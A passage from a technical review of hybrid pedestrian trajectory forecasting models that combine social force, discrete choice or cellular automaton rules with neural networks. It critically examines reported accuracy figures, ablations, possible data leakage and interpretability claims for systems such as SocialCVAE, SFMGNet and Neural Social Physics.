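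SocialCVAE's reported errors are extremely low, with an ADE of 0.03 m and an FDE of 0.02 m on ETH/UCY, and 1.48 and 1.06 pixels on SDD, but they are not comparable with ordinary best-of-20 scores. An ordinary evaluation chooses the best of 20 complete paths. Xiang and colleagues instead sampled 20 points at every step, kept the one closest to the true position and continued from there, which allows about four quadrillion different paths over 12 steps. Selecting by the true position at every step probably explains why the final error is lower than the average error, when forecasts normally get worse with time.

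NSP-SFM, a social force model with learned parts, is a fairer comparison because it uses the same step-by-step scheme as SocialCVAE. Its average and last-step errors are 0.03 and 0.06 m on ETH/UCY, and 1.78 and 3.44 pixels on SDD. SocialCVAE's average error is the same on ETH/UCY and 17% lower on SDD, with a larger advantage at the last step.

Xiang and colleagues also tested versions of the system on SDD with parts removed or replaced:

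| Version of SocialCVAE | ADE / FDE (pixels) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.48 / 1.06 |
| Coarse velocity straight from the LSTM, without attention | 1.76 / 1.57 |
| Coarse forecast from NSP-SFM's attraction to a goal | 1.56 / 2.71 |
| Generator without the energy map | 8.64 / 13.72 |

Leaving out the energy map makes the average error almost six times as large, but something else probably went wrong in that version too. Two other networks in the same comparison, CSR and S-CSR, use the same step-by-step scheme and the same kind of generator, which also receives only the past track. Their average errors are 4.87 and 2.77 pixels, much lower than that of the version without the map. The increase is therefore weaker evidence for feeding expert output into a network than it would be if the missing map alone had caused it.

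The version with NSP-SFM's goal attraction suggests a smaller gain from the energy map. Its errors are 0.22 and 0.73 pixels lower than those of NSP-SFM, which also starts from an attraction to a goal but doesn't give its generator the energy map. The two systems differ in other ways too, but a gain of this size is more plausible.

The map also takes time to compute. Xiang and colleagues call their method computationally inefficient because it predicts the map for one pedestrian at a time.

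### Interpretable Social Anchors

An expert model can also score a set of possible moves, and a network adds its own scores to these. *Interpretable Social Anchors for Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Sifringer and Alahi, 2021) starts from a discrete choice model, a type of model that economists and transport researchers use to predict which of several options a person will pick. The model gives each option a score, called its utility, and assumes that people choose the option with the highest utility.

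Here a pedestrian has 15 options at each time step, made up of five directions and three speeds relative to their current movement. Kothari and colleagues call these options social anchors. The utility of option k is

u_k = β_dir·dir_k + β_occ·occ_k + β_C·col_k + β_acc·L_k,acc + β_dec·L_k,dec

The first term represents the tendency to keep the same direction. The second makes an option less attractive if other people are near it, and the third does the same if somebody is heading straight towards it. The last two describe how the pedestrian speeds up or slows down in response to the speed of a leader, somebody ahead who is going the same way. The formulas come from earlier research on walking, and training sets the weights β.

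The network adds two terms:

s_k = u_k + h_k + p_k

It computes h_k from the pedestrian's past movement and p_k from the neighbours. The program turns the totals into probabilities with the same formula that produces attention scores. With illustrative numbers for three of the options:

| Option | Rules, u | Network, h + p | Total, s | Probability from the rules alone | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
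| Keep going | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Slow down | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Turn left | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Kothari and colleagues show a scene in which the rules favour slowing down behind a leader, but the network's score makes the model predict that the pedestrian is more likely to keep going. In another scene, the leader is closer, and the leader-following rule outweighs the network's score, which favours constant speed. A reader can see whether the rules or the network decided the outcome and, if the rules did, which one. If the network did, the reader learns only that its score was higher.

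Fifteen moves are too coarse for an accurate path, so the network also adjusts the position each move leads to. At each step of the forecast, the program picks the most probable move and applies its adjustment.

Kothari and colleagues tested the system on TrajNet++, a benchmark of scenes selected because pedestrians interact in them. The results for the real recordings, with one forecast per person, are:

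| Model | ADE / FDE (m) | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with pooling | 0.57 / 1.24 | 5.5% |
| The same LSTM with direction normalisation | 0.62 / 1.32 | 4.5% |
| Social Anchors | 0.62 / 1.32 | 4.2% |

Direction normalisation means rotating the scene at every step so that the pedestrian always faces the same way. The choice model requires it, because its options are relative to the pedestrian's heading, but any network can use it. Compared with the plain LSTM, Social Anchors has slightly larger errors and fewer collisions. Nearly all of this difference also appears when the LSTM uses direction normalisation without the choice model.

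On TrajNet++'s synthetic data, Social Anchors had errors of 0.22 and 0.45 m and a collision rate of 0.4%. A direction-normalised LSTM without the rules did slightly better, with 0.20 m, 0.43 m and 0.1%. The rules therefore reduced accuracy slightly, which is reasonable for a component meant to explain the forecast.

A more serious problem is that the meaning of the weights becomes unclear once the network has added its terms. Social Anchors builds on a choice model from *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning* (2018), which has one set of inputs for the interpretable part and another for the network. *Combining Discrete Choice Models and Neural Networks through Embeddings* (2021) describes keeping the two sets separate as an important condition for interpretable parameters, but the rules and the network in Social Anchors use the same tracks.

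Suppose the rule about keeping direction adds 1.0 to the score for going straight. Training could reduce that to 0.4 and have the network add the other 0.6 without changing any forecast. The weight β_dir would then no longer measure how strongly people tend to keep their direction, although it would still appear to.

### Expert knowledge in the training penalty

A more recent design uses a hand-written formula only during training. Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Entropy Informer*, describe their system as driven by both a model and data. The network is an Informer, a type of transformer, and it receives tracks and an image of the scene. The hand-written part is a measure of how irregular a path is, the information entropy:

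H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of steps that fall into each interval of length. H is 0 if all 12 steps of a path are about equally long, and 1 if six are short and six are long. Jiang and colleagues calculate similar values for velocity and acceleration and add them up. The training penalty is the distance between the true path and the closest of 20 samples, plus the difference in entropy between the predicted and the true path. The penalty is therefore higher when the network predicts stop-and-go walking for somebody who walked evenly.

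The entropy term reduced the average errors on ETH/UCY from 0.27 and 0.55 m to 0.26 and 0.51 m. The plain Informer had errors of 0.37 and 0.76 m, so most of the improvement came from a learned module for interactions and from training on the closest of several samples. Jiang and colleagues ran the system ten times with the entropy term and ten times without it. The differences were statistically significant, so the gain is probably real but small.

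They also write that the framework improves interpretability, but the formula isn't used to make forecasts after training, and it leaves no force, energy or utility for a reader to inspect. Speed is another obstacle. Jiang and colleagues report that a forecast takes 1.51 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian at normal speed to walk about 2 m, compared with 0.04 seconds for Social LSTM.

### Can the network ignore the expert model?

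The main objection to feeding an expert model's output into a neural network is that the network may learn to ignore it. Training rewards only accurate forecasts, so if the network can do equally well from the pedestrian's track alone, the weights on the expert input may shrink towards zero. It would then be wrong to explain a forecast by the expert input, even though that input is still part of the system.

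The network is quite likely to ignore the expert model's output, because the expert model usually calculates its forces or energies from the same tracks that the network receives. The output may be a more convenient form of that information, but it adds no new observations.

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) showed that trained networks ignore inputs their designers consider essential. After training, they removed all the neighbours from the networks' input and measured the errors again. The table gives their results for Trajectron++. nuScenes is a dataset of city traffic, and SportVU contains the movements of basketball players.

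| Dataset | ADE / FDE with neighbours | ADE / FDE without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.31 / 0.52 |
| nuScenes | 0.49 / 0.77 | 0.49 / 0.77 |
| SportVU | 4.86 / 5.31 | 6.62 / 8.98 |

On the pedestrian and traffic data, the neighbours made almost no difference to the forecast. When Makansi and colleagues added a random person from another moment or scene, that person contributed about as much as the real neighbours. In basketball, where players constantly react to each other, removing the other players increased the average error by 36%. The network can evidently learn to use interactions, but training on the usual benchmarks does little to encourage this.

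The finding matters for hybrids whose expert part describes interactions, although Trajectron++ is not itself a hybrid. It is also hard to reconcile with the SocialCVAE ablation. On SDD, Makansi and colleagues found that PECNet, another network, had an average error of 9.29 pixels with neighbours and 9.28 without them. On the same dataset, Xiang and colleagues found an almost sixfold difference when they left out the energy map. The contrast may arise partly because the map also shows buildings, or because SocialCVAE uses interactions better than PECNet does. Still, it is another reason to doubt that the map accounts for all of the difference Xiang and colleagues found.

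### Testing whether the expert output matters

The most direct way to test the expert output's effect is to remove it from a trained network and see what changes. The tester has to choose what to replace it with, because zeros can have a meaning of their own. In SocialCVAE, an energy map of all zeros means that nobody is nearby, a case that will have occurred in training. A forecast path of all zeros may mean that the pedestrian is standing still, which is a specific prediction rather than a missing input.

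Xiang and colleagues trained a second network without the expert output, which tests whether that output helps to produce an accurate network. Removing the expert output from a finished network instead tests whether that network's forecasts depend on it.

Removal can underestimate an input if another one carries the same information. Without the energy map, for example, a network might still work out the danger from the neighbours' tracks. Makansi and colleagues therefore used Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over all combinations of the other inputs. Suppose a network has only two inputs, a track and a risk map, and these average errors:

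| Inputs | Error (m) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 |
| Risk map only | 1.8 |
| Track only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.5 |

Adding the map reduces the error by 0.2 m without the track and by 0.1 m with it, so the map's Shapley value is the average, 0.15 m. Adding the track reduces the error by 1.4 m without the map and by 1.3 m with it, so the track's value is 1.35 m. The two values add up to the full improvement of 1.5 m, and the track accounts for 90% of it. Makansi and colleagues warn that a low value may mean the network has failed to learn a real influence, rather than that people ignore their neighbours.

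Another test is to change the expert output alone. In the correction example, an engineer could raise the expert forecast from 6.0 to 7.0 m. If the correction stays at −1.2 m, the final forecast rises to 5.8 m, so the expert model has its full effect. If the correction changes to −2.2 m, the final forecast is still 4.8 m because the network has cancelled out the increase. The system is then a pure neural network, even though it still adds a correction to the expert forecast.

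This test can miss the problem if the network does not receive the expert forecast as an input. The network may have learned to reconstruct the forecast from the track and cancel it in normal use, but its output would not adjust to the artificial change. In that case, it is more informative to train a second network without the expert part and compare the two.

The direction of the change also matters. If the engineer mirrors SocialCVAE's energy map so that an approaching person appears on the left instead of the right, the predicted path should shift to the other side. A path that moves towards the high energy would show that the network uses the map, but not in the way a reader would assume.

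The change in the forecasts themselves is also important to measure, not only the change in their average error. If removing the expert output moves one forecast 0.5 m closer to the true position and another 0.5 m farther away, the average error stays the same, but both forecasts have changed, and one may now put the pedestrian in front of the car.

### Limiting the network's share

Some designers change the training so that the expert part keeps a substantial role. In a sum of an expert part and a network, as Richter and Kilbertus (2026), in *OrthoReg*, point out, the network could learn everything and the expert part could drop to zero. A common remedy is to penalise the size of the correction. If r is the expert model's error and c is the correction, training minimises

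(r − c)² + λc²

and the best correction is c = r/(1 + λ). With an expert error of −1.2 m and λ = 0.25, the network subtracts only 0.96 m, which leaves an error of 0.24 m. The penalty discourages the network from taking over the expert model's work, but it also shrinks corrections that the forecast needs.

A small correction may still duplicate the expert model. To discourage this, Richter and Kilbertus multiply the correction by each term of the expert part, average the product over the data and penalise the square of the result. Suppose the expert repulsion is 1 in one encounter and 2 in another. If the corrections are 0.2 and 0.4, the average product is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5. The network is making the repulsion 20% stronger, which a change in the expert model's own parameter could also do. If the corrections are 0.4 and −0.2, the average product is zero, so the network is adding something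 that a stronger or weaker repulsion could not.

Richter and Kilbertus prove that their penalty limits the overlap, but the proof does not cover networks that calculate their correction from the expert model's output. Many residual models do this, including the one for pushed objects. Richter and Kilbertus tested their method on general dynamical systems, not pedestrians.

*Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation* (2022) describes a penalty on the difference between the hybrid's predicted distribution and the expert model's. *DynSSM* (2026), a model of how vehicles move, limits the network's correction within the forecast itself by scaling it and passing it through a gate with a value between 0 and 1. With a gate of 0.5, a correction of −1.2 m would become −0.6 m.

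All these limits on the network's corrections work best when the expert model is nearly right. When a social force model fails to predict a pedestrian's turn into the road, the forecast needs a large correction, which a strong penalty or a half-closed gate would reduce.

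## What happens when a neural network fills in the terms of an expert model?

In these hybrids, the expert equation makes the forecast and a neural network supplies some of the quantities in it. For example, the social force model's driving force is (v₀e − v)/τ. A network can calculate a separate relaxation time τ for each pedestrian from their recent track, instead of using one value for everybody. The program puts that value into the equation, adds the other forces and computes the next position as usual.

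Every forecast passes through the expert model's equation, so the network cannot bypass it. But the network can give the equation's terms almost any value, and the fitted value of a term such as "repulsion" may partly represent something else, even when it produces the right path.

### Why the equation must be differentiable

Recordings contain pedestrians' positions but not the forces acting on them, and nobody can measure a pedestrian's relaxation time to give the network a correct value to learn from. The training program therefore compares predicted positions with recorded ones and works out how each weight in the network affected the error. This requires the derivative of the predicted position with respect to every quantity the network supplies.

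In the earlier example, a pedestrian walking at 1.0 m/s towards a standing person moved about 0.43 m in 0.4 s. The distance was

1.0 · 0.4 + ½ · 0.4² · (0.4/τ − 0.45), with τ = 0.5 s

Suppose the recorded pedestrian moved only 0.40 m. The derivative of the distance with respect to τ is −½ · 0.4² · 0.4/τ² ≈ −0.13, so each extra 0.01 s of relaxation time shortens the step by about 1.3 mm. The training program therefore adjusts the network's weights so that τ rises a little. Over a 12-step forecast, each position also affects the forces at the next step, so the program has to carry the derivatives back through all 12 steps. This doesn't work for a rule with a sudden jump, such as "stop if the car is closer than 5 m", because a small change in a weight usually leaves the rule's outcome unchanged. The derivative is then zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

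As in calibration, different parameter values can fit equally well. A relaxation time of 0.90 s would produce the recorded 0.40 m, but so would keeping the original relaxation time and raising the repulsion strength from 2 to 3.6 m/s². This single step is not enough to determine whether the pedestrian is slow to speed up or avoids other people more strongly.

An alternative to using derivatives is to change each weight slightly and rerun the simulation, but this is slow. *Deep Social Force* (Kreiss, 2021) found it more than ten times slower than using derivatives, even for a network with about ten parameters. *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Traffic and Pedestrian Models via Neural Networks* (Lester and Nguyen, 2026) uses a method that needs one forward simulation and one backward calculation, however many parameters there are. Rerunning the simulation for each of 10,000 parameters would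 take 10,001 runs.

### Learning the shape of a force

Kreiss used derivatives to let a neural network learn the shape of the repulsion. In the social force model, the repulsion is like a hill around each person, with the force pushing others down the slope. Helbing and Molnár gave the hill an exponential shape. Kreiss and Alahi (2019), in *Next Steps for Social Force with Big Data*, had argued that this restriction was unnatural and that the model would stay interpretable with other shapes. People can plot and read a hill of any shape.

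On simulated paths, a small network recovered the exponential hill from one encounter between two pedestrians, and a larger one, with about 10,000 parameters, recovered a lopsided hill that makes people pass each other on a particular side. When Kreiss simulated a corridor with such a hill, everyone had moved to the right-hand side after 40 seconds. A hill with a sharp tip in front also prevented the deadlock in which two people meet head-on and stop.

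Training on a real recording from the UCY data did not converge, and it failed entirely unless the network was first fitted to simulated paths. The resulting curve was repulsive below 1 m and attractive above it. Kreiss suggests that the attraction came from the many groups of friends in the recording. If so, the curve is still easy to read, but it mixes avoidance of strangers with attraction between friends, which the original model keeps in separate terms.

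Lester and Nguyen fitted both kinds of model with the same method. With eight pedestrians walking for 120 seconds, a social force model with fitted parameters deviated from the reference paths by 0.12 m, and a model whose forces came from a neural network deviated by 0.11 m. Their own richer model, which added terms for motivation and damping, did worse, at 0.18 m. The experiments were small, with one run per model, no separate test paths and no real trajectory archives, so the one-centimetre difference is weak evidence of which model would predict better on a street.

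Lester and Nguyen's more useful test was to recover known parameters from simulated traffic. They simulated five cars with a vehicle length of 5 m and a lead car moving at 30 m/s, then estimated both values from the paths alone. The method recovered the speed but gave a length of 4.17 m. They suggest one reason is that the equation contains only the ratio of the drivers' reaction strength to the vehicle length, so different pairs of values produce the same paths. The data were noise-free and came from the same equation they were fitting. Real pedestrians do not follow the equation exactly, so a good fit to their paths is even weaker evidence that the parameters are right.

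### Wiring the force equation into a network

In *Generating Reliable and Efficient Predictions of Human Motion*, Antonucci, Rosati Papini and colleagues (2020) built a network whose structure follows the driving-force term. One part estimates the desired velocity from the last second of movement, another estimates the current velocity, and the network subtracts the second from the first. It has 123 trainable parameters, compared with AgentFormer's 6 million.

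The network learned from 800 simulated walks. A simulator computes the forces on pedestrians before it moves them, so it can supply the force at every moment, and the network can learn forces directly instead of through the resulting positions. However, the network learns to imitate the simulator, so this training cannot correct mistakes in how the simulator models walking.

On ETH/UCY, the network's average errors were 0.45 and 1.07 m, worse than the 0.39 and 0.83 m that Schöller and colleagues measured for constant velocity. It did not have a lower ADE than constant velocity in any of the five scenes. Its errors were still close to those of constant velocity, even though it was trained without any data from real pedestrians.

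A second network adds repulsion from walls, with one learned number for its strength and one for its range. This network needs the destination as an input, because a pedestrian's path could bend because of a wall or because the goal is off to one side. Antonucci and colleagues therefore run one forecast for each possible exit and keep the one that best matches the pedestrian's movements. In a real hallway with three exits, the method took about six seconds to identify the correct exit, which is longer than a car usually has. They left forces between pedestrians for later work.

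### How SFMGNet works

SFMGNet, by Hossain and colleagues, fills that gap. It extends Antonucci and colleagues' design to four modules, each a small network modelled on one term of the social force equation:

| Module | Main inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Recent positions, direction to the destination | Acceleration towards the destination |
| Obstacles | Distance and direction to the nearest obstacle point | Repulsion from obstacles |
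| Other pedestrians | Distance and direction to up to nine neighbours | Repulsion from people |
| Group | Angle to turn to see companions, direction to the group's centre | Pull towards the group |

The module for other pedestrians has nine copies, one per neighbour, and another network combines their outputs. A final layer combines the four forces into one acceleration.

All the training data came from 1,000 simulated runs of 30 seconds each, in which 2 to 10 pedestrians walked through crossing passageways. Some runs included a group of two to four people. The simulator was a social force model with a group force. Hossain and colleagues trained the modules separately, then trained the recombining layer. They used half of the data for training and the rest for development and testing.

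To show that a person can interpret the forecasts, they went through the forces on one pedestrian in the ETH scene, number 85, who is walking with a companion while six others are nearby. The total force is small and almost constant, which fits a steady walk with slight changes of direction. The separate forces give more detail:

- The goal force starts positive, falls to about zero by the 12th time step and keeps falling. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the pedestrian is adjusting their speed to the surroundings.
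- The obstacle force is low and constant, because the nearest boundary is far away.
- The repulsion from other people is strong, as one might expect with seven people around.
- The group force is also strong, which they interpret as a wish to stay close to the companion.

This is much more than a hidden state offers. An engineer who doubted the forecast could see at once which force was unusually large.

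The same plots show the forces from a plain social force simulation of pedestrian 85, which differ considerably from SFMGNet's. The simulated repulsion from other people is close to zero, and the simulated group force is much weaker. Hossain and colleagues treat SFMGNet's values as more realistic. But SFMGNet learned its forces from this kind of simulator, not from real pedestrians, so it is unclear where better values could have come from. Unless the two simulations used different settings, the modules may have reproduced the simulator's forces poorly on a scene unlike their training data, and the explanation of pedestrian 85's behavior would then be an interpretation of those errors.

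### Testing SFMGNet's accuracy

Hossain and colleagues report average errors of 0.15 and 0.26 m on ETH/UCY, against 0.39 and 0.83 m for constant velocity and 0.44 and 0.98 m for Social LSTM. The constant velocity and Social LSTM figures match Antonucci and colleagues' table exactly, and none of the comparison figures come from new runs under the same conditions.

SFMGNet's result is also remarkable because the model makes only one forecast per person, from 1.2 seconds of movement. Its errors are still lower than the 0.20 and 0.32 m of MoFlow, a network trained on real recordings and scored on the best of its 20 predicted paths. A lead this large over all comparable models needs an explanation, and the extra information that SFMGNet received is the obvious candidate.

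SFMGNet used published annotations of pedestrians' groups and destinations, which the models it was compared with did not have. Annotators can watch a whole recording, including the part the model is supposed to forecast. Hossain and colleagues also describe a method for estimating the destination from past movement alone, and it is not clear how they combined the two sources.

Their own tests with modules removed make it possible to check how much each kind of information matters. The figures are ADE in metres:

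| Scene | Constant velocity | Goal force only | Plus obstacles | Plus other people | Plus group (complete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| ETH | 0.58 | 2.92 | 3.23 | 2.14 | 0.10 |
| University | 0.46 | 1.12 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Zara 1 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Zara 2 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.39 | 1.30 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

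On average, the group force reduces the error from 0.59 to 0.15 m, but 93% of that reduction comes from the ETH scene, where the error falls from 2.14 to 0.10 m. Hossain and colleagues conclude that groups are very important, but if groups explained the reduction, the force should help most where they are most common. Zara 2 has more groups per person than ETH (58 among 204 people, compared with 61 among 360), yet the force reduces the error there by only 2 cm.

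The size of the change is also implausible. If the groups in the ETH scene averaged three people, about half of the pedestrians were in one. If everyone else's forecasts stayed the same, the group members' error would have to be about 4 m for the overall error to rise to 2.14 m. Forecasting that they all stood still would give an error of about 3.5 m at normal walking speed, and leaving out the group force does not make people harder to predict than that. More likely, the versions without the group force fail in this scene for some other reason, and the group module's input happens to correct this. Hossain and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the recombining layer after removing a module. If they did not, its weights would still have been tuned to the missing force.

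In the other four scenes, group information explains little of the improvement over constant velocity. Without it, the average error is 0.20 m, compared with 0.35 m for constant velocity. The destination alone does not explain the improvement either, because the version with only the goal force also had a destination, and its errors are at least twice as large as constant velocity's in every scene.

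The large improvement in these four scenes comes from the obstacle module, which cuts the average error from 0.90 to 0.23 m. This is odd, because Antonucci and colleagues say obstacles had mostly negligible influence in these recordings, and Hossain and colleagues themselves found only a weak obstacle force on pedestrian 85.

One possible explanation is that the inputs revealed where the pedestrians really went. The distance and direction to a known obstacle point fix a person's position. For example, if the nearest point is a lamp post at (0, 0) and the input places the pedestrian 5 m due east of it, the pedestrian must be at (5, 0). Hossain and colleagues calculate these inputs, and the direction to the group's centre, at every time step of the recording. They do not say whether the forecast used those values or new ones based on the predicted positions. If it used the recorded values,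 the modules would have received information about the true path during the 4.8 seconds they were supposed to predict.

If the true path leaked into the forecast, that would explain why a module for distant obstacles helps so much, and how a network trained only on simulations could beat networks trained on real people. It would also fit SFMGNet's ratio of FDE to ADE on the ETH scene, which is only 1.4, whereas an error that grows steadily over 12 steps gives a ratio of about 1.85. These results don't prove there was a leak, but a rerun that recalculated every input from the predicted positions would show whether there was. Until then, the 0.15 m is poor evidence that this kind of hybrid is more accurate than a neural network.

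### Do SFMGNet's forces still add up?

In the social force model, a repulsion of 0.5 m/s² always changes the acceleration by that amount. SFMGNet's recombining layer does something more complicated:

acceleration = ReLU((sum of the forces) · W₁) · W₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer adds the forces first, but can then treat positive and negative totals differently.

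Suppose the weights leave a positive total force unchanged and halve a negative one. If a pedestrian has a goal force of 0.8 and a repulsion of −0.5, the total and the acceleration are both 0.3. Without the repulsion, the acceleration would be 0.8, so the repulsion reduces it by its full size, 0.5. If the goal force is only 0.3, the total is −0.2 and the acceleration is −0.1. Without the repulsion, the acceleration would be 0.3, so the same repulsion now reduces it by only 0.4. The weights can also mix directions, so that a purely forward force causes some sideways movement.

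The layer can learn to pass the sum through unchanged, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Hossain and colleagues do not report whether it did. The simplest fix would be to leave the layer out and add the forces, as in the original equation.

A similar problem affects the obstacle module. It passes the repulsion through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and maps zero to 0.5. A very distant obstacle should exert no force, but in the published formula it produces a constant 0.5 before the final rescaling. Unless the later weights cancel this offset, a constant force remains. Hossain and colleagues interpret the constant obstacle force on pedestrian 85 as a wish to keep a safe distance, but it may partly come from this offset.

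### Neural Social Physics

Yue, Manocha and Wang (2022), in *Human Trajectory Prediction via Neural Social Physics*, keep the plain sum:

acceleration = goal force + repulsion from people + repulsion from the environment

Neural Social Physics (NSP) is a framework whose social force version, NSP-SFM, was compared with SocialCVAE. Unlike SFMGNet, NSP learns from real recordings, so its equation has to be differentiable.

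A separate network first produces a map of likely destinations, and the program samples a destination from it. The desired speed is the speed needed to reach that destination in the time remaining. If the destination is 6.0 m away and 4.8 seconds remain, the desired speed is 1.25 m/s. If the pedestrian has covered only 2.0 m after 2.4 seconds, the desired speed rises to 4.0/2.4 ≈ 1.67 m/s. A network with an LSTM supplies the relaxation time.

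The repulsion from another person keeps its exponential form, and a second network sets its strength for each pair of people at each step. Only people within a sector ahead of the pedestrian exert this force. The environment force points away from the centre of the obstacles in the pedestrian's view and is inversely proportional to the distance. One learned strength applies to all obstacles.

These forces give one path for each destination. NSP adds a random shift at every step to cover movements that the forces cannot explain, such as a person getting distracted. A variational model generates the shifts from the pedestrian's last few positions. Yue and colleagues trained the goal force first, then the other two forces, and finally the random part with all the forces frozen. This order stops the random part from changing what the forces mean, but the random shifts can still move the pedestrian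 off the path the forces give.

NSP had average errors of 0.17 and 0.24 m on ETH/UCY when judged on the best of 20 paths. Y-Net, the best purely neural model in the comparison, had errors of 0.18 and 0.27 m. NSP's lead was larger on SDD, where it still compares reasonably well with the language model MoRE, which had errors of 6.4 and 9.5 pixels in 2026.

| Model, best of 20 on SDD | ADE / FDE (pixels) |
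|---|---|
| Y-Net | 7.85 / 11.85 |
| Social forces with hand-set parameters, sampled destinations | 7.54 / 10.81 |
| NSP, goal force only | 6.57 / 10.68 |
| NSP, all three forces | 6.52 / 10.61 |

In a later thesis, Yue (2024) reports that accuracy improved by up to 70%. That figure comes from the step-by-step scoring described for SocialCVAE, so the ordinary best-of-20 scores are a better guide.

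The table is good evidence that an expert equation can be competitive, since even a social force model with hand-set parameters beat Y-Net once it had sampled destinations. Using networks to set the parameters cut the ADE by another 14%, but the repulsion from people and obstacles together improved it by less than 1%. Yue and colleagues point out that they trained the goal force first, so it had already accounted for most of the movement. They add that the other forces matter for irregular paths around obstacles.

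Most of the accuracy comes from knowing where people are going, which NSP predicts with a neural network. When a pedestrian at the kerb may or may not cross, the destination map determines whether the model predicts a crossing. If it does, the forces explain how the pedestrian gets to the far side, but not why the model predicted that destination, because the network that produced it has no forces to inspect.

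The learned relaxation times also depend on ranges that Yue and colleagues chose for each scene. The network can only pick values from 0.1 to 1.1 for the ETH and Hotel scenes, and from 2.2 to 3.2 for the university scene. Every simulated pedestrian at the university must therefore react more slowly than any at ETH or Hotel. People may well walk differently on a crowded campus, but a difference this large suggests that τ partly compensates for something else in the model. Somebody would also need to choose a range before a car could use the model on a new street.

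Yue and colleagues interpret individual forecasts more cautiously than Hossain and colleagues do, stressing that their explanations are plausible but not the only possible ones. In one scene, a pedestrian steers away from the straight line to the destination, and the plotted forces show a strong repulsion from people ahead. In another, the environment force dominates because the pedestrian is right next to a car.

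### Crowds denser than the training data

An equation may help most in situations that the recordings do not cover. Two people cannot occupy the same spot, and a repulsive force applies this principle at any crowd density, whereas a neural network has to extrapolate from the encounters in its training data.

To test this, Yue and colleagues put 32 simulated people into the Zara 2 scene, where the recordings never show more than 14 at once, and between 50 and 200 into an SDD scene with a recorded maximum of 11. There are no true paths for these crowds, so they counted the share of pairs that collided:

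| Scene | People | Y-Net | S-CSR | NSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zara 2 | 32 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| SDD | 50 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| SDD | 100 | 5.7% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| SDD | 200 | 4.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Two hundred people form 19,900 pairs, so NSP's 0.5% collision rate still means about 100 collisions, compared with roughly 240 for S-CSR and 900 for Y-Net. The three models were much closer on the ordinary test recordings, with 0.43% for NSP on ETH/UCY and just over 0.7% for the other two.

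The comparison is biased towards NSP, however. Y-Net and S-CSR need 3.2 seconds of observed movement to make a forecast, and since these crowds did not exist, Yue and colleagues used NSP to simulate those seconds. Y-Net and S-CSR therefore had to continue paths generated by another model, while NSP continued its own and was given everyone's destination. Yue and colleagues also did not test NSP without repulsion, so it is uncertain how much of its advantage comes from the repulsive force. And a low collision rate shows only that the paths are possible, not that real people would take them.

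### Cellular automata with learned parts

A cellular automaton is harder to train in this way because each step ends with a random draw. A small change in a weight changes the probability of entering a cell but usually not which cell is drawn, so the program cannot trace a later error back to that weight. Designers can avoid the problem by training on single steps and raising the probability of the cell that a recorded pedestrian entered.

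*An Artificial Neural Network Framework for Pedestrian Walking Behavior Modeling and Simulation*, by Kielar and Borrmann, describes an early example by Shao from 2009. Shao's network uses the height of the ground and the occupancy of nearby cells to adjust the probabilities in a cellular automaton, so that slopes influence where people step. It was trained on data from a virtual experiment. Kielar and Borrmann went further and let a network choose each pedestrian's speed and turn without any grid rules. Their simulated pedestrians only sometimes walked around a person standing in a corridor, and Kielar and Borrmann judged the network unreliable.

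*A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Cellular Automata Model for Crowd Simulation* (2019) keeps the automaton's rules but uses reinforcement learning, which improves decisions through trial and reward, to produce a navigation map that guides groups towards a goal. The automaton uses this map at each step, much as the older model uses its static floor field, and handles the interactions between individuals. A person could still inspect the map and the rules separately.

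*Modeling and simulation using artificial neural network-embedded cellular automata* (Kim and Kim, 2020) applies a similar approach to vehicles, using a network to supply parameters and functions for an automaton that predicts traffic congestion.

A neural cellular automaton replaces the whole rule of a cellular automaton with a network, which learns one rule from data and applies it at every cell. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026) explains that even a grid of on/off cells, each responding to its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, has 2⁵¹² possible rules, far too many to search by hand. *Learning Traffic Flow Dynamics with Stochastic Physics-Informed Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses this approach for road traffic, where older automata had hand-written steps for accelerating, slowing down and braking at random. *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes simulations of growing cities,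 forests and the spread of methane.

A fully learned rule would remove most of what makes a pedestrian automaton readable. The grid would remain, and a person would know that only nearby cells can influence a step. But the network's weights would replace the preference matrix, the floor fields and the rule for occupied cells, and the forecast would still be rounded to cells 40 cm wide.

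## How can an expert model steer, limit or overrule a neural network?

In the hybrids described so far, the expert model supplies part of the calculation that produces the path. Rules can also act on a network that makes the forecast on its own. They can steer which road users the network attends to, limit the movements it can output, penalize it during training for paths that break a rule, or replace forecasts that look wrong. For a car, it matters whether the rule holds for every forecast or only for most.

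### Steering the attention

In *TPK*, Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) used a rule to guide attention scores in HPTR, a transformer that predicts traffic from a map and recent tracks. They found that HPTR's attention sometimes made little sense. In one scene, a road user directly ahead barely influenced the forecast, while one far behind influenced it strongly. They added a final attention layer between road users, with separate copies for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. They guided this layer with a hand-written importance score called the directed-gradient social force model (DG-SFM).

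The score uses the social force model's repulsion, which is strongest close to a road user, as a measure of personal space. Its presence part is the strength of the predicted road user's own field at the neighbour's position. Its approach part measures how much further the predicted road user will move into the neighbour's space over the next second if both keep their current velocities:

approach = V(one second from now) − V(now)

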